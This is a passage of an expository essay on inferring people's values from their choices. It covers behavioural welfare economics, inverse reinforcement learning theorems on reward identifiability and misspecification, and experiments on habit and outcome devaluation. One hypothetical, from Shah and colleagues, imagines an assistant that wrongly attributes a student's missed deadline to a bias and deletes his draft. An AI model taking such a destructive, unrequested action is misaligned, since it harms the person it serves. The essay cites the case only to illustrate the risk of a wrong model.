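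There is no obvious reason why being handed a mug should double its value, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Similarly, the time of day does not make an apple the correct snack.

In a 2009 paper, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a method for cases where a person's choices vary with the setting. They describe each choice by the objects available and by its "ancillary conditions", features of the setting that may influence behaviour but that the economist treats as irrelevant to welfare. In a cafeteria, the dishes are the objects and their places on the counter are ancillary conditions. The economist first discards choices made when something impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out her decision. He then ranks one object above another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If a customer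 never takes liquorice when another sweet is available, wherever they are placed, liquorice ranks below the other sweets. If she takes whichever of the chocolate and the banana is at eye level, the method leaves the two unranked.

Suppose the woman picks the novel on Saturday mornings and the feed on weekday nights. If all these choices count, the method ranks neither option above the other. An economist who decided that tiredness had impaired her weekday choices would discard them and conclude that she prefers the novel. One who thought they just showed what she likes when tired would keep them. Both economists have the same choice data, so the result depends on whether they think tiredness impaired her choices.

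Other economists go further and try to calculate the preferences a person would have without her errors. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but his answers conflict with expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The three economists propose estimating how he distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses, removing both effects, and choosing the treatment by his corrected preferences.

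Infante and colleagues test this on a famous puzzle, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000),

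and the second implies the reverse. The correction would treat these people as if they had misjudged the probabilities. But the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and they would presumably repeat them accurately if asked. The difference between certainty and 99% simply feels larger to them than the difference between 11% and 10%. That conflicts with expected utility theory, but it is not a false belief.

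### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think this case shows a general fault in how economists "purify" preferences. Economists who do this treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist's job is to recover the undistorted preferences. In their view, nothing in psychology supports this picture. A psychologist can explain why prominent dishes sell by describing how display affects attention and how attention affects the weight a customer gives to taste or health. The explanation works the same way whichever dish the customer takes, and calling one choice an error adds nothing to it.

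They illustrate this with a customer called Joe, who takes cream cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to work out which is better overall, because there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If there is none, he makes no mistake in reasoning by taking whichever dish catches his eye. His choices would then depend on the display as much as Joe's do, despite his perfect reasoning, and Joe would have no hidden preference for an economist to recover.

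Infante and colleagues allow exceptions. They accept that an energy customer who picks a more expensive tariff for the same product has probably made a mistake, because the options can be ranked by the size of the bill, regardless of how she sees them.

Hausman replied that one can identify Joe's preference without imagining anyone inside him. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is good evidence that health matters more to him than cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's (2016) rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'*, describes a Joe who regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but who would also have regretted the fruit if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake. He values both health and small pleasures, and how he balances them depends on where he is. Asking him which Joe is the real one doesn't help, because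 his answer may also depend on where he is.

The rejoinder is a good argument against treating a single regret as decisive, but it assumes that Joe regrets eating the cake as much as he regrets missing it. If he regretted eating the cake for days but had forgotten the missed cake by the time he sat down, or if he regularly left his money at home to avoid temptation, that would be evidence for Hausman's reading.

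Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, replies more thoroughly on behalf of Bernheim and Rangel. She accepts much of the criticism. If hidden preferences are meant to be actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against her own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what a person would prefer in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. This is a general problem for full-information theories. Someone who had all available information might no longer want to read, but that wouldn't show whether reading serves her interests while she is still ignorant.

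Thoma proposes starting from desires instead of a ranking of options. A cafeteria customer wants food that is healthy, tasty and cheap, and she forms a preference between dishes only when she has to choose. Her desires may be too vague to settle how much taste is worth how much health. Chocolate one day and a banana the next may then both serve them acceptably, and the economist should leave the two unranked. If she always avoids liquorice, liquorice probably serves her desires worse than the alternatives. The economist doesn't need to assume an inner agent with a complete ranking, and a gap in the ranking need not mean that she reasoned badly.

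This appears to rescue Bernheim and Rangel's method, though Thoma agrees with Infante and colleagues that inconsistent choices don't justify a complete ranking. The drawback of Bernheim and Rangel's method is that it often gives no advice. Thoma also acknowledges that it permits a mild paternalism, since an economist may overrule people's choice of means while respecting their ends. Someone who thinks people have a right to make their own mistakes could object even to that.

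Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answered the criticisms that Sugden had repeated in a 2018 book, and Sugden (2021) maintained that most work in the field still relies on an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of to a flawless process of reasoning inside her. That avoids the inner agent, but SuperReasoner's difficulty remains if several rankings would fit her attitudes equally well.

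Thoma reports a more precise test for mistakes from Bernheim's later work. A choice is mistaken if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with information the person has, and if she would otherwise have chosen differently. Suppose the woman opens the feed each night expecting to watch for ten minutes and stays for an hour. Her choice meets the first condition, because her phone's weekly report shows how long she watches. Whether it meets the second depends on what she would have done had she expected to stay for an hour, which her viewing record doesn't show. One way to find out would be to remind her of last week's total just before she picks up the phone and see whether she still opens the feed.

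## How machines infer values from behaviour, and why behaviour is not enough

A computer scientist who wants a machine to learn from the woman's evenings faces a harder version of the economist's problem, because one evening affects the next. An hour with the feed may leave her too tired to read tomorrow. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with such sequences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it.

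A machine could also copy what she does without inferring a reward function, but copying is little help in situations she has never faced. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) illustrates this with a self-driving car. The car's designers could try to list everything a good driver does and weight each item, including how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. They could instead use a reward function learned from human drivers, which, if correct, would still apply on roads none of those drivers had driven.

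### Working back to a reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assume that the person behaves optimally and look for reward functions that would make her behaviour optimal. The machine needs to know which states she can be in, which actions she can take, and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It also needs her discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which she multiplies a reward for each step she waits for it. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

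Suppose the woman is either rested or tired each evening. The feed always leaves her tired the next evening and the novel always leaves her rested. Her policy is to open the feed every time. Let r be the reward of a rested evening and t the reward of a tired one. Ng and Russell proved that her policy is optimal if and only if

(P_feed − P_novel)(I − γP_feed)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. Here R lists the two rewards, I is the identity matrix, and each P is a table of the probabilities that an action takes her from one state to another.

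The right-hand part, (I − γP_feed)⁻¹R, is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state onward if she keeps opening the feed. From a tired evening this is t + γt + γ²t + …, or t/(1 − γ). From a rested evening it is r + γt/(1 − γ). The first bracket subtracts the value of a rested evening, where the novel leads, from the value of a tired evening, where the feed leads. The difference is t − r, so the condition is t ≥ r.

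The machine would therefore infer that she likes being tired at least as much as being rested. It would reach this absurd conclusion because the list of states leaves out watching, which she enjoys. If the designer had included that state, the machine could have assigned the reward to it.

Even with a better list, many reward functions would fit. For example, if r and t are both zero, every policy is optimal, including hers. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as a central difficulty. They choose the reward function that makes each observed action beat the next best one by the widest margin, while capping the size of the rewards and penalising large ones. If the cap is 1 and the penalty is slight, the solution here is t = 1 and r = −1. Linear programming finds such solutions efficiently. But the rule is a heuristic. It assumes that she prefers what she already does as strongly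 as possible, and nothing in her evenings shows that her preference is that strong.

A machine usually has a record of only some of her evenings rather than her whole policy. Ng and Russell's method for this case describes each state by features, such as hours slept or minutes spent laughing, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The machine starts with random weights and one randomly generated policy. It then adjusts the weights so that her behaviour scores as far as possible above the policies generated so far. It works out the best policy for the new weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats the process. If she reads a book because her late father loved it, and no feature records that, no choice of weights can represent her reason.

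### Choices with noise and choices with habit

Nobody behaves optimally every night, and The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell themselves named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work. The usual response is to assume that people choose noisily, taking better options more often than worse ones. If U(c) is the utility of option c, the probability that she picks it is

P(c) = exp(βU(c)) / Σ exp(βU(c′)),

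where the sum runs over all her options. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the three standard models in the field, along with perfect optimality and a model in which people also favour plans that leave their behaviour varied. For choices that affect later ones, U(c) stands for the total discounted reward she would get by taking c now and acting optimally afterwards.

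Suppose she opens the feed on 80% of nights and the novel on the other 20%, so the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum and leaves

ln(P(feed)/P(novel)) = β(U(feed) − U(novel)).

If β = 1, the feed's utility exceeds the novel's by ln 4, or about 1.39. If β = 2, the gap is only about 0.69. We can't estimate β and the gap separately from how she spends her evenings, but the feed has the higher utility for any positive β.

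Now suppose that habit also pushes her towards the feed, whatever she thinks of it. Let h be the amount that habit adds to the log-odds. The equation becomes

ln 4 = β(U(feed) − U(novel)) + h.

If β = 1 and h = 2, the feed's utility minus the novel's is 1.39 − 2, or about −0.61. Under these assumptions, the same data imply that she values the novel more than the feed.

| Habit adds to the log-odds | Utility of feed minus utility of novel | How often she would open the feed without the habit |
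|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 60% |
| 1.39 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.61 | 35% |
| 3 | −1.61 | 17% |

With the habit in place, every row predicts that she opens the feed on 80% of nights. Another year of evenings would measure the 80% more precisely but would not help distinguish between the rows. Allowing for noise does not help, because the noisy-choice formula always makes the better option more frequent. It can explain an occasional lapse, but if she lapses on four nights out of five, a machine using the formula will infer that she wants to open the feed.

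### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

The habit term separates what she values from the process that turns her values into action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this separation completely general. They define a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that

p(R) = π.

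The planner contains all of a person's reasoning, biases and habits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if applying p to R gives the policy she follows. Each row of the table above is in effect a different pair that produces the same evening behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has a perfect description of the person's policy, including what she would do in situations that have not yet come up, and an accurate model of her environment, so observing her further would add nothing. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Conversely, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads the planner to that policy.

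Researchers already knew of milder kinds of ambiguity. For example, doubling every reward makes no practical difference because the ranking of options stays the same. If a person always acts optimally, watching her in enough different environments can remove much of the remaining doubt. This does not work when her rationality is unknown, because she may be biased one way at home and another on holiday.

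Armstrong and Mindermann call three especially simple compatible pairs degenerate. The policies here involve no chance, so suppose the woman opens the feed every weeknight and the novel every Saturday morning.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always returns her policy | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and merely runs through a routine |
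| Takes whatever has the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does each time |
| Takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly perverse and always does what she least wants |

A helpful assistant would have no reason to do anything for the woman who wants nothing. It would keep the rational woman to her routine, and it would hide the perverse woman's phone on weeknights and her novel on Saturdays. If it assumed the wrong pair, no record of her behaviour would reveal the mistake, because all three pairs predict the same actions.

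Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how costly such a mistake could be. The regret of a policy is the reward that the best policy would have collected minus the reward that this one collects. If a machine has no idea which reward function is right, then whatever policy π it follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

For some reward function, the machine's regret is at least half the worst regret possible. Suppose the assistant must choose between starting the feed and opening the novel, and each is worth something between −1 and 1. If it always starts the feed, its regret could be 2, because the feed might be worth −1 and the novel 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is never more than 1. It cannot guarantee anything better, since whichever option it favours might be the worse one. This is a worst-case bound,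 so it doesn't imply that a machine would usually do this badly.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer a simple one. This preference might rule out the theory that a woman does whatever she least wants. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether it does using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

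A program that produces the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the woman's behaviour needs only a little more code to produce her policy, because it just applies p to R. A little more code then turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, such as one where p ignores the reward and returns the policy, or one where R gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy recommends. The degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complicated than the simplest pair that fits.

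The same method produces a pair with the opposite reward function. Define the planner −p as the one that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Suppose she values reading but habit holds her back. With a couple of extra minus signs, a program that describes this would instead describe a woman who dislikes reading just as strongly, but whose planner pursues what she dislikes and is held back by habit in the same way. The two programs are almost equally short, so favouring the simpler one isn't a reliable way to tell what she wants from its opposite.

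Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a person, one that fits human judgements about her rationality, is considerably more complicated than the degenerate pairs. One of their arguments is that such an account must include the strength of each bias. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The fact that people are prone to this bias does not by itself explain the difference.

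They also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. The people Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked about the Allais paradox disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A description of someone's values and mistakes therefore contains information about the person who wrote it, which no program could get from the behaviour of the person described alone.

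These arguments are plausible, but the main conclusion does not depend on them, because even if the reasonable account were the simplest, the reverse account would be about as simple.

A critic could instead object to measuring simplicity by the length of a program, because length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the correct account of the woman, but they would have to know that account first. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign in a few lines, as ordinary languages can. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

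Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, each of which puts nearly all the complexity on one side. But a combination of them could still meet the requirement, such as one in which the woman wants nothing on weeknights and on Saturdays wants exactly what she does.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

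The result depends on allowing the planner to be any function. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They think a few such assumptions might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

People evidently do infer values from behaviour. If a man swears when he misses his train, everybody on the platform concludes that he wanted to catch it, not that he wanted to miss it and swears when he is pleased. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. That would explain why people often agree about what someone wants and when he is being irrational.

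Asking the woman what she values would not solve the machine's problem, because in this framework speaking is one more action, and her policy includes telling a friend on Sunday that she would rather read. The perverse planner is as consistent with that remark as with her evenings. A designer who treats the remark as an honest report of her values has added a normative assumption. This assumption is sensible, but it needs exceptions for politeness and wishful thinking, and someone has to decide what they are. In his later research agenda, Armstrong tries to set out such assumptions in detail.

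Another possibility is to examine the person's reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but her choice fits both. If we could read her reasoning as a computer program, we could see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

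This works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning actually represents that chance. Activity in a real brain isn't labelled, so someone studying hers would have to decide which activity represents an expectation and which a desire. Even so, the example shows a limit of the theorem, which covers only inference from behaviour, not from other kinds of evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. This may conflate two questions. If preferences are real mental states, as Dietrich and List hold, then what the woman wants is a hidden fact about her, and an assumption that helps a machine find it is closer to psychology than to ethics. Whether a given want should count, or whether her tiredness makes a choice a mistake, is a separate question that even complete knowledge of her brain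 might not settle.

### Modelling biases and learning them

In practice, a designer can model a few of the many biases that psychologists have described, rather than consider every possible planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this method uses probabilities to infer a person's biases and preferences at the same time.

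Suppose the woman enjoys the feed at once but benefits from the novel a day later, when she has slept well, and that she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. If the feed is worth 10 and the novel 15, then at nine in the evening the feed counts for 10 and the novel for 15/2, or 7.5, so she opens the feed. Three days earlier, the feed counts for 10/4, or 2.5, and the novel for 15/5, or 3, so she plans to read. Someone who discounted by the same factor each day would never change her mind just because the evening had come closer.

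A machine given her discounting rule, but not how much she values the novel and the feed, could use this reversal to estimate their relative value. Her plan shows that the novel is worth more than 1.25 times as much to her as the feed, and her choice on the night shows that it is worth less than twice as much. A machine that assumed steady discounting would treat her plans and choices as inconsistent.

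The calculation makes a normative assumption by treating the discounting as part of the planner and the undiscounted numbers as what she values. Someone could reply that she cares more about an evening once it arrives, and that her plan on Monday has no special authority over her choice on Thursday.

A machine that assumes the wrong bias when inferring a person's values can do worse than one that assumes no bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, stays up late and still misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work. A machine that instead attributed his behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he could do it again.

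Shah and colleagues therefore tried to have a machine learn the biases from data. They simulated people with various biases moving around a grid where some squares carried rewards, others carried penalties, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. One kind of simulated person discounted hyperbolically and gave in to temptation, stopping at a small reward on the way to a large one. Another foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it. Others were too confident that their moves would succeed, or not confident enough, or could see only nearby rewards.

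The researchers used a neural network as the planner and trained it to reproduce a simulated person's moves from a map and its rewards. They then held the network fixed and adjusted their guess about the rewards on a new map until the network's output matched the observed moves.

Theorem 1 also applies here, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way on similar maps, and they tried two ways of ruling out the reversed reward function. In one, they gave the machine the true rewards on some of the maps, so it could learn how the person's moves related to them. In the other, the machine started from the assumption that the person was close to optimal.

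Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could lead to better guesses about the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit. The researchers concluded that for the foreseeable future machines would need to combine learning with built-in knowledge of human biases. The finding about accuracy may be out of date, since it depended on the networks available in 2019, but the need for assumptions remains because it follows from the theorem.

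To apply the method to the woman, the machine would need some choices where her goal is already known. For example, everyone might agree that she wants to catch her Friday morning train. The machine could learn how she plans on those mornings and use that to interpret her evenings. But she may be good at catching trains and still bad at going to bed on time. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases for different tasks.

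### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any model a designer can build will be wrong in some respects. This would matter little if a small error in the model caused only a small error in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues (2023) derived bounds on the second error in terms of the first. Skalse and Abate object that these results assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also object that many of the results rely on a technical condition called strong log-concavity, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it normally holds.

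Skalse and Abate also object to Hong and colleagues' use of the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards to measure error. Suppose one reward function puts the feed ahead by 0.01 and another puts the novel ahead by 0.01. The lists are very close, but an assistant would recommend the feed under the first and the novel under the second. Two functions that put the feed ahead by 10 and by 1,000 are far apart as lists but lead to the same recommendation.

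In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and the longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate ask instead whether the inferred reward function recommends the right actions. They show that the noisy-choice model is guaranteed to identify the best actions for a person, whatever her values are, if and only if she takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. The probabilities need not otherwise follow the model's formula.

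This condition allows for many kinds of error, but habit can break it. If habit adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing the feed and β is 1, the machine will wrongly infer that anyone who prefers the novel by less than 2 prefers the feed. That includes the woman, who prefers the novel by only 0.61. The machine will get the direction right for someone who loves reading enough to overcome the habit on most nights.

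If the best plan is unavailable, a machine needs to know how the person would rank the others. Skalse and Abate prove that the noisy-choice model recovers the whole ranking only if its sole error is in β. If the designer instead assumes that the person is perfectly rational, the method tolerates no error, whether the aim is to recover the whole ranking or just the best actions.

They also show that a machine that is even slightly wrong about how she discounts the future can make large errors. Suppose we choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. If her discount factor is γ, these additions cancel along any sequence of states, except for a term that depends only on where she started, so the change has no effect on her behaviour.

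Suppose a designer assumes that γ is 0.90 when it is really 0.91. A machine using 0.90 could add 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to its inferred reward and fit her behaviour exactly as well as before. The added term equals 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which doesn't change which actions are best for her, minus 0.01Φ(s′), which can. If Φ is 1,000 for a tired evening and 0 for a rested one, the inferred reward now includes a penalty of 10 for every tired evening, and her behaviour provides no evidence against it.

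Skalse and Abate measure error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, the greatest possible distance. They prove that one cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake in γ. The same is true of a small mistake about how likely each action is to lead to each result. These are worst-case results. A machine that penalised large rewards, as Ng and Russell's does, would be less likely to choose such an extreme Φ, but only because of the penalty, since the evidence could not rule that Φ out.

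Skalse and Abate also show that no continuous model of behaviour, including the noisy-choice model, can guarantee that a tiny change in observed behaviour will cause only a small error in the inferred values. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof uses people who barely prefer one option to the other. With β = 1, someone who prefers the feed by 0.01 opens it on 50.25% of nights, and someone who prefers the novel by 0.01 opens the feed on 49.75%. Distinguishing 50.25% from an even split with ordinary statistical confidence would take about 160,000 evenings, or more than 400 years. A machine could easily get such a weak preference backwards, but the person would lose very little if it did. Skalse and Abate say that reward functions so close to zero are probably unlikely.

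Their results about new situations are more worrying, because they hold even if the model of the person is exactly right. Suppose the woman sleeps well after half of her evenings with the feed. The feed might be worth 4 to her however she sleeps, or 10 when she sleeps well and −2 when she sleeps badly, or −2 when she sleeps well and 10 when she sleeps badly. Its average value is 4 in all three cases, so she behaves the same way in each. If a new setting on her phone then lets her sleep well on nine nights out of ten, the averages become 4, 8.8 and −0.8. If the novel is worth 3, the assistant should now offer the feed in the first two cases and the novel in the last. We can rule out the last case by common sense, since few people prefer to sleep badly, but we know that about people in general, not from watching her. Handling new situations like this, which copying her behaviour could not do,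 was one of the main reasons for inferring a reward function.

Experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the theorems. Chan and colleagues (2021) tried many models of irrationality drawn from psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, these experiments found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model improved. So it is still worth making models of people more accurate, even if an imperfect model can't guarantee that the inferred reward will be accurate.

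Skalse and Abate recommend testing learned reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of data. For the woman, the obvious other source is her remark that she would rather read. If the designer assumes that she means it, the novel must have higher utility for her than the feed, and habit must add more than 1.39 to the log-odds that she opens the feed. The designer can then predict that if the habit stops affecting her during a fortnight away from her usual sofa and routine, she will read on more than half of the evenings. If she still opened the feed as often as before, the designer would have to conclude either that the habit had persisted while she was away or that she did not mean what she said.

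## How habits separate what people do from what they value

If the woman reads more when she is away from her sofa, that would suggest the sofa and the hour had partly kept her from reading. Psychologists define habit in a way that makes this likely. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits*, describe habits as dispositions to respond in a certain way. Cues activate these dispositions automatically because the cues were present when the person responded that way before. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, though he knows it is closed for renovations. The familiar route prompts him to walk there, and he thinks about where he is going only when he reaches the barrier.

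A person can have a habit in this sense without having a habitual preference. The professor doesn't want to arrive at a closed door. If the woman's evenings are like his walk, sitting down after dinner prompts her to pick up her phone whether or not she prefers the feed to the novel. Although a want is at least some evidence of what a person values, a response to a cue may not be.

### The devaluation test

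A rat that presses a lever because it wants food looks just like a rat that presses from habit, as long as the food is good. To tell them apart, an experimenter can spoil the food and see whether the pressing stops.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then taught some of the rats to associate the pellets with illness by pairing them with injections of lithium chloride. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered pellets, so they could not learn that pressing was no longer worthwhile by tasting a new one. The rats that associated the pellets with illness pressed less than the others,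 which suggests that they had been pressing to get something they valued.

After much longer training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want, according to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Researchers call this a habit. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many such studies, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions for two different foods, found no habit even after extensive training.

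Ignorance can also keep an animal pressing. In later experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, rats that had been ill once after sucrose kept pressing for it unless they had tasted it again in the meantime. They apparently had to discover that they now disliked it. Rescorla, using different apparatus, found that rats could adjust without the second taste. Similarly, a man may keep buying a brand of coffee after the maker has ruined the recipe because he hasn't yet tasted the new version.

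### Looking for habits in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported a human version of the test in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009). Participants pressed one button for M&M's when they saw one image and another button for corn chips when they saw a different image. Sixteen people trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and another sixteen trained for six times as long over three days. Everyone then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the buttons for three minutes without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the food they had tired of, but the three-day group did not cut back on it any more than on the other food.

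De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to show that extra training produces habits in people, twice with a version of this task, and failed each time. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practised each signal 33 times showed no stronger habit of protecting the disconnected wrist than students who had practised it twice.

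Two other teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also repeated the food experiment and found that three days of training had no more effect than one. But most participants in both the one-day and three-day groups kept pressing for the food they had just eaten too much of. Both teams concluded that the task created habits so easily that one day was enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a more mundane explanation. Nobody had to eat what they earned during the test, so a participant who was full of corn chips could still want some for later, or might press to relieve boredom. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food, and devalued one of the two outcomes by making it cost the students money. The length of training still made no difference, but most students now behaved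 as if they were pursuing a goal. Those who seemed to act from habit were more likely to have failed to understand that the outcome had become bad. When the researchers reanalysed the two earlier teams' data, they again found more habit-like pressing where the devaluation had worked less well. They had not planned this reanalysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises here too, since the same presses could come from either a habit or a wish to take some corn chips home. The experimenters could make progress by changing what a press was worth, which someone with only the woman's viewing record cannot do.

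Habits are easier to find when people have little chance to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people fell back on a trained response when they had to answer quickly but followed their goals when they had more time. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a phone game produced habits, although the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. But the researchers had to exclude about half the participants from the first version and had not yet tested whether the task predicts habits in everyday life.

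So even after long practice, people can generally still act on their goals when they are paying attention. But the woman on her sofa after a day's work may not be paying much attention.

### Stale popcorn

Habits built up over years may be stronger than those formed in a laboratory in three days. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) studied one long-standing habit, eating popcorn at the cinema. They gave 98 people in a campus cinema a box of popcorn, either an hour or seven days old, before fifteen minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people ate the same kinds of popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos. In a second experiment, 89 people watched trailers in the cinema while holding a box with a handle that left only one hand free for eating, either their usual hand or the other one.

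Participants also said how often they ate popcorn at the cinema, which was the measure of habit. The table gives the estimated effect of staleness on the share of the box people ate, in percentage points.

| Where and how they ate | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema, first experiment | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| Meeting room | −11 | −17 | −23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | −12 | −1 | +9 |
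| Cinema, other hand | 0 | −6 | −13 |

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. In the first experiment, those with above-average habits rated it 2.70 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for the fresh. Yet in the cinema, strong-habit participants ate about 63% of the box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale. They ate less of the stale popcorn when they were in the meeting room or used their non-dominant hand. A machine that judged preferences by weighing the boxes after the film would wrongly conclude that habitual eaters hardly care about freshness.

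The individual results are less certain than this summary suggests. Neal and colleagues say that people with strong habits ate the same percentage of stale and fresh popcorn in the cinema, but the estimate is 10 percentage points less of the stale popcorn, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to over 20 points. The people in the meeting room had answered flyers, while those in the cinema had come to see a film, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The second experiment avoids this problem because everyone was in the cinema and the researchers randomly assigned which hand people ate with, session by session. But its key pattern was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how much each person liked the popcorn and whether liking mattered less to people with strong habits. They suggest the sample may have been too small for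 that analysis.

If the finding is right, a designer could learn more from slightly disrupting a habit than from observing it undisturbed for another month. The assistant could move the feed's icon to a different screen for a week, which would leave the videos just as enjoyable. If the woman then watched much less, some of her viewing had probably depended on the automatic movement of her thumb. The drop would not show that all of it had, and a large enough obstacle would also put off someone who really wanted to watch.

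### How much of a day is habit

For *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues asked 105 people in Britain and Australia what they were doing, six times a day for a week. They distinguished habitual instigation, when habit prompts someone to start an action, from habitual execution, when habit helps them carry it out smoothly. For example, someone might decide to drive to a new restaurant and then change gear out of habit. By the participants' own reports, habit prompted 65% of their actions and helped them carry out 88%, while 76% matched their intentions.

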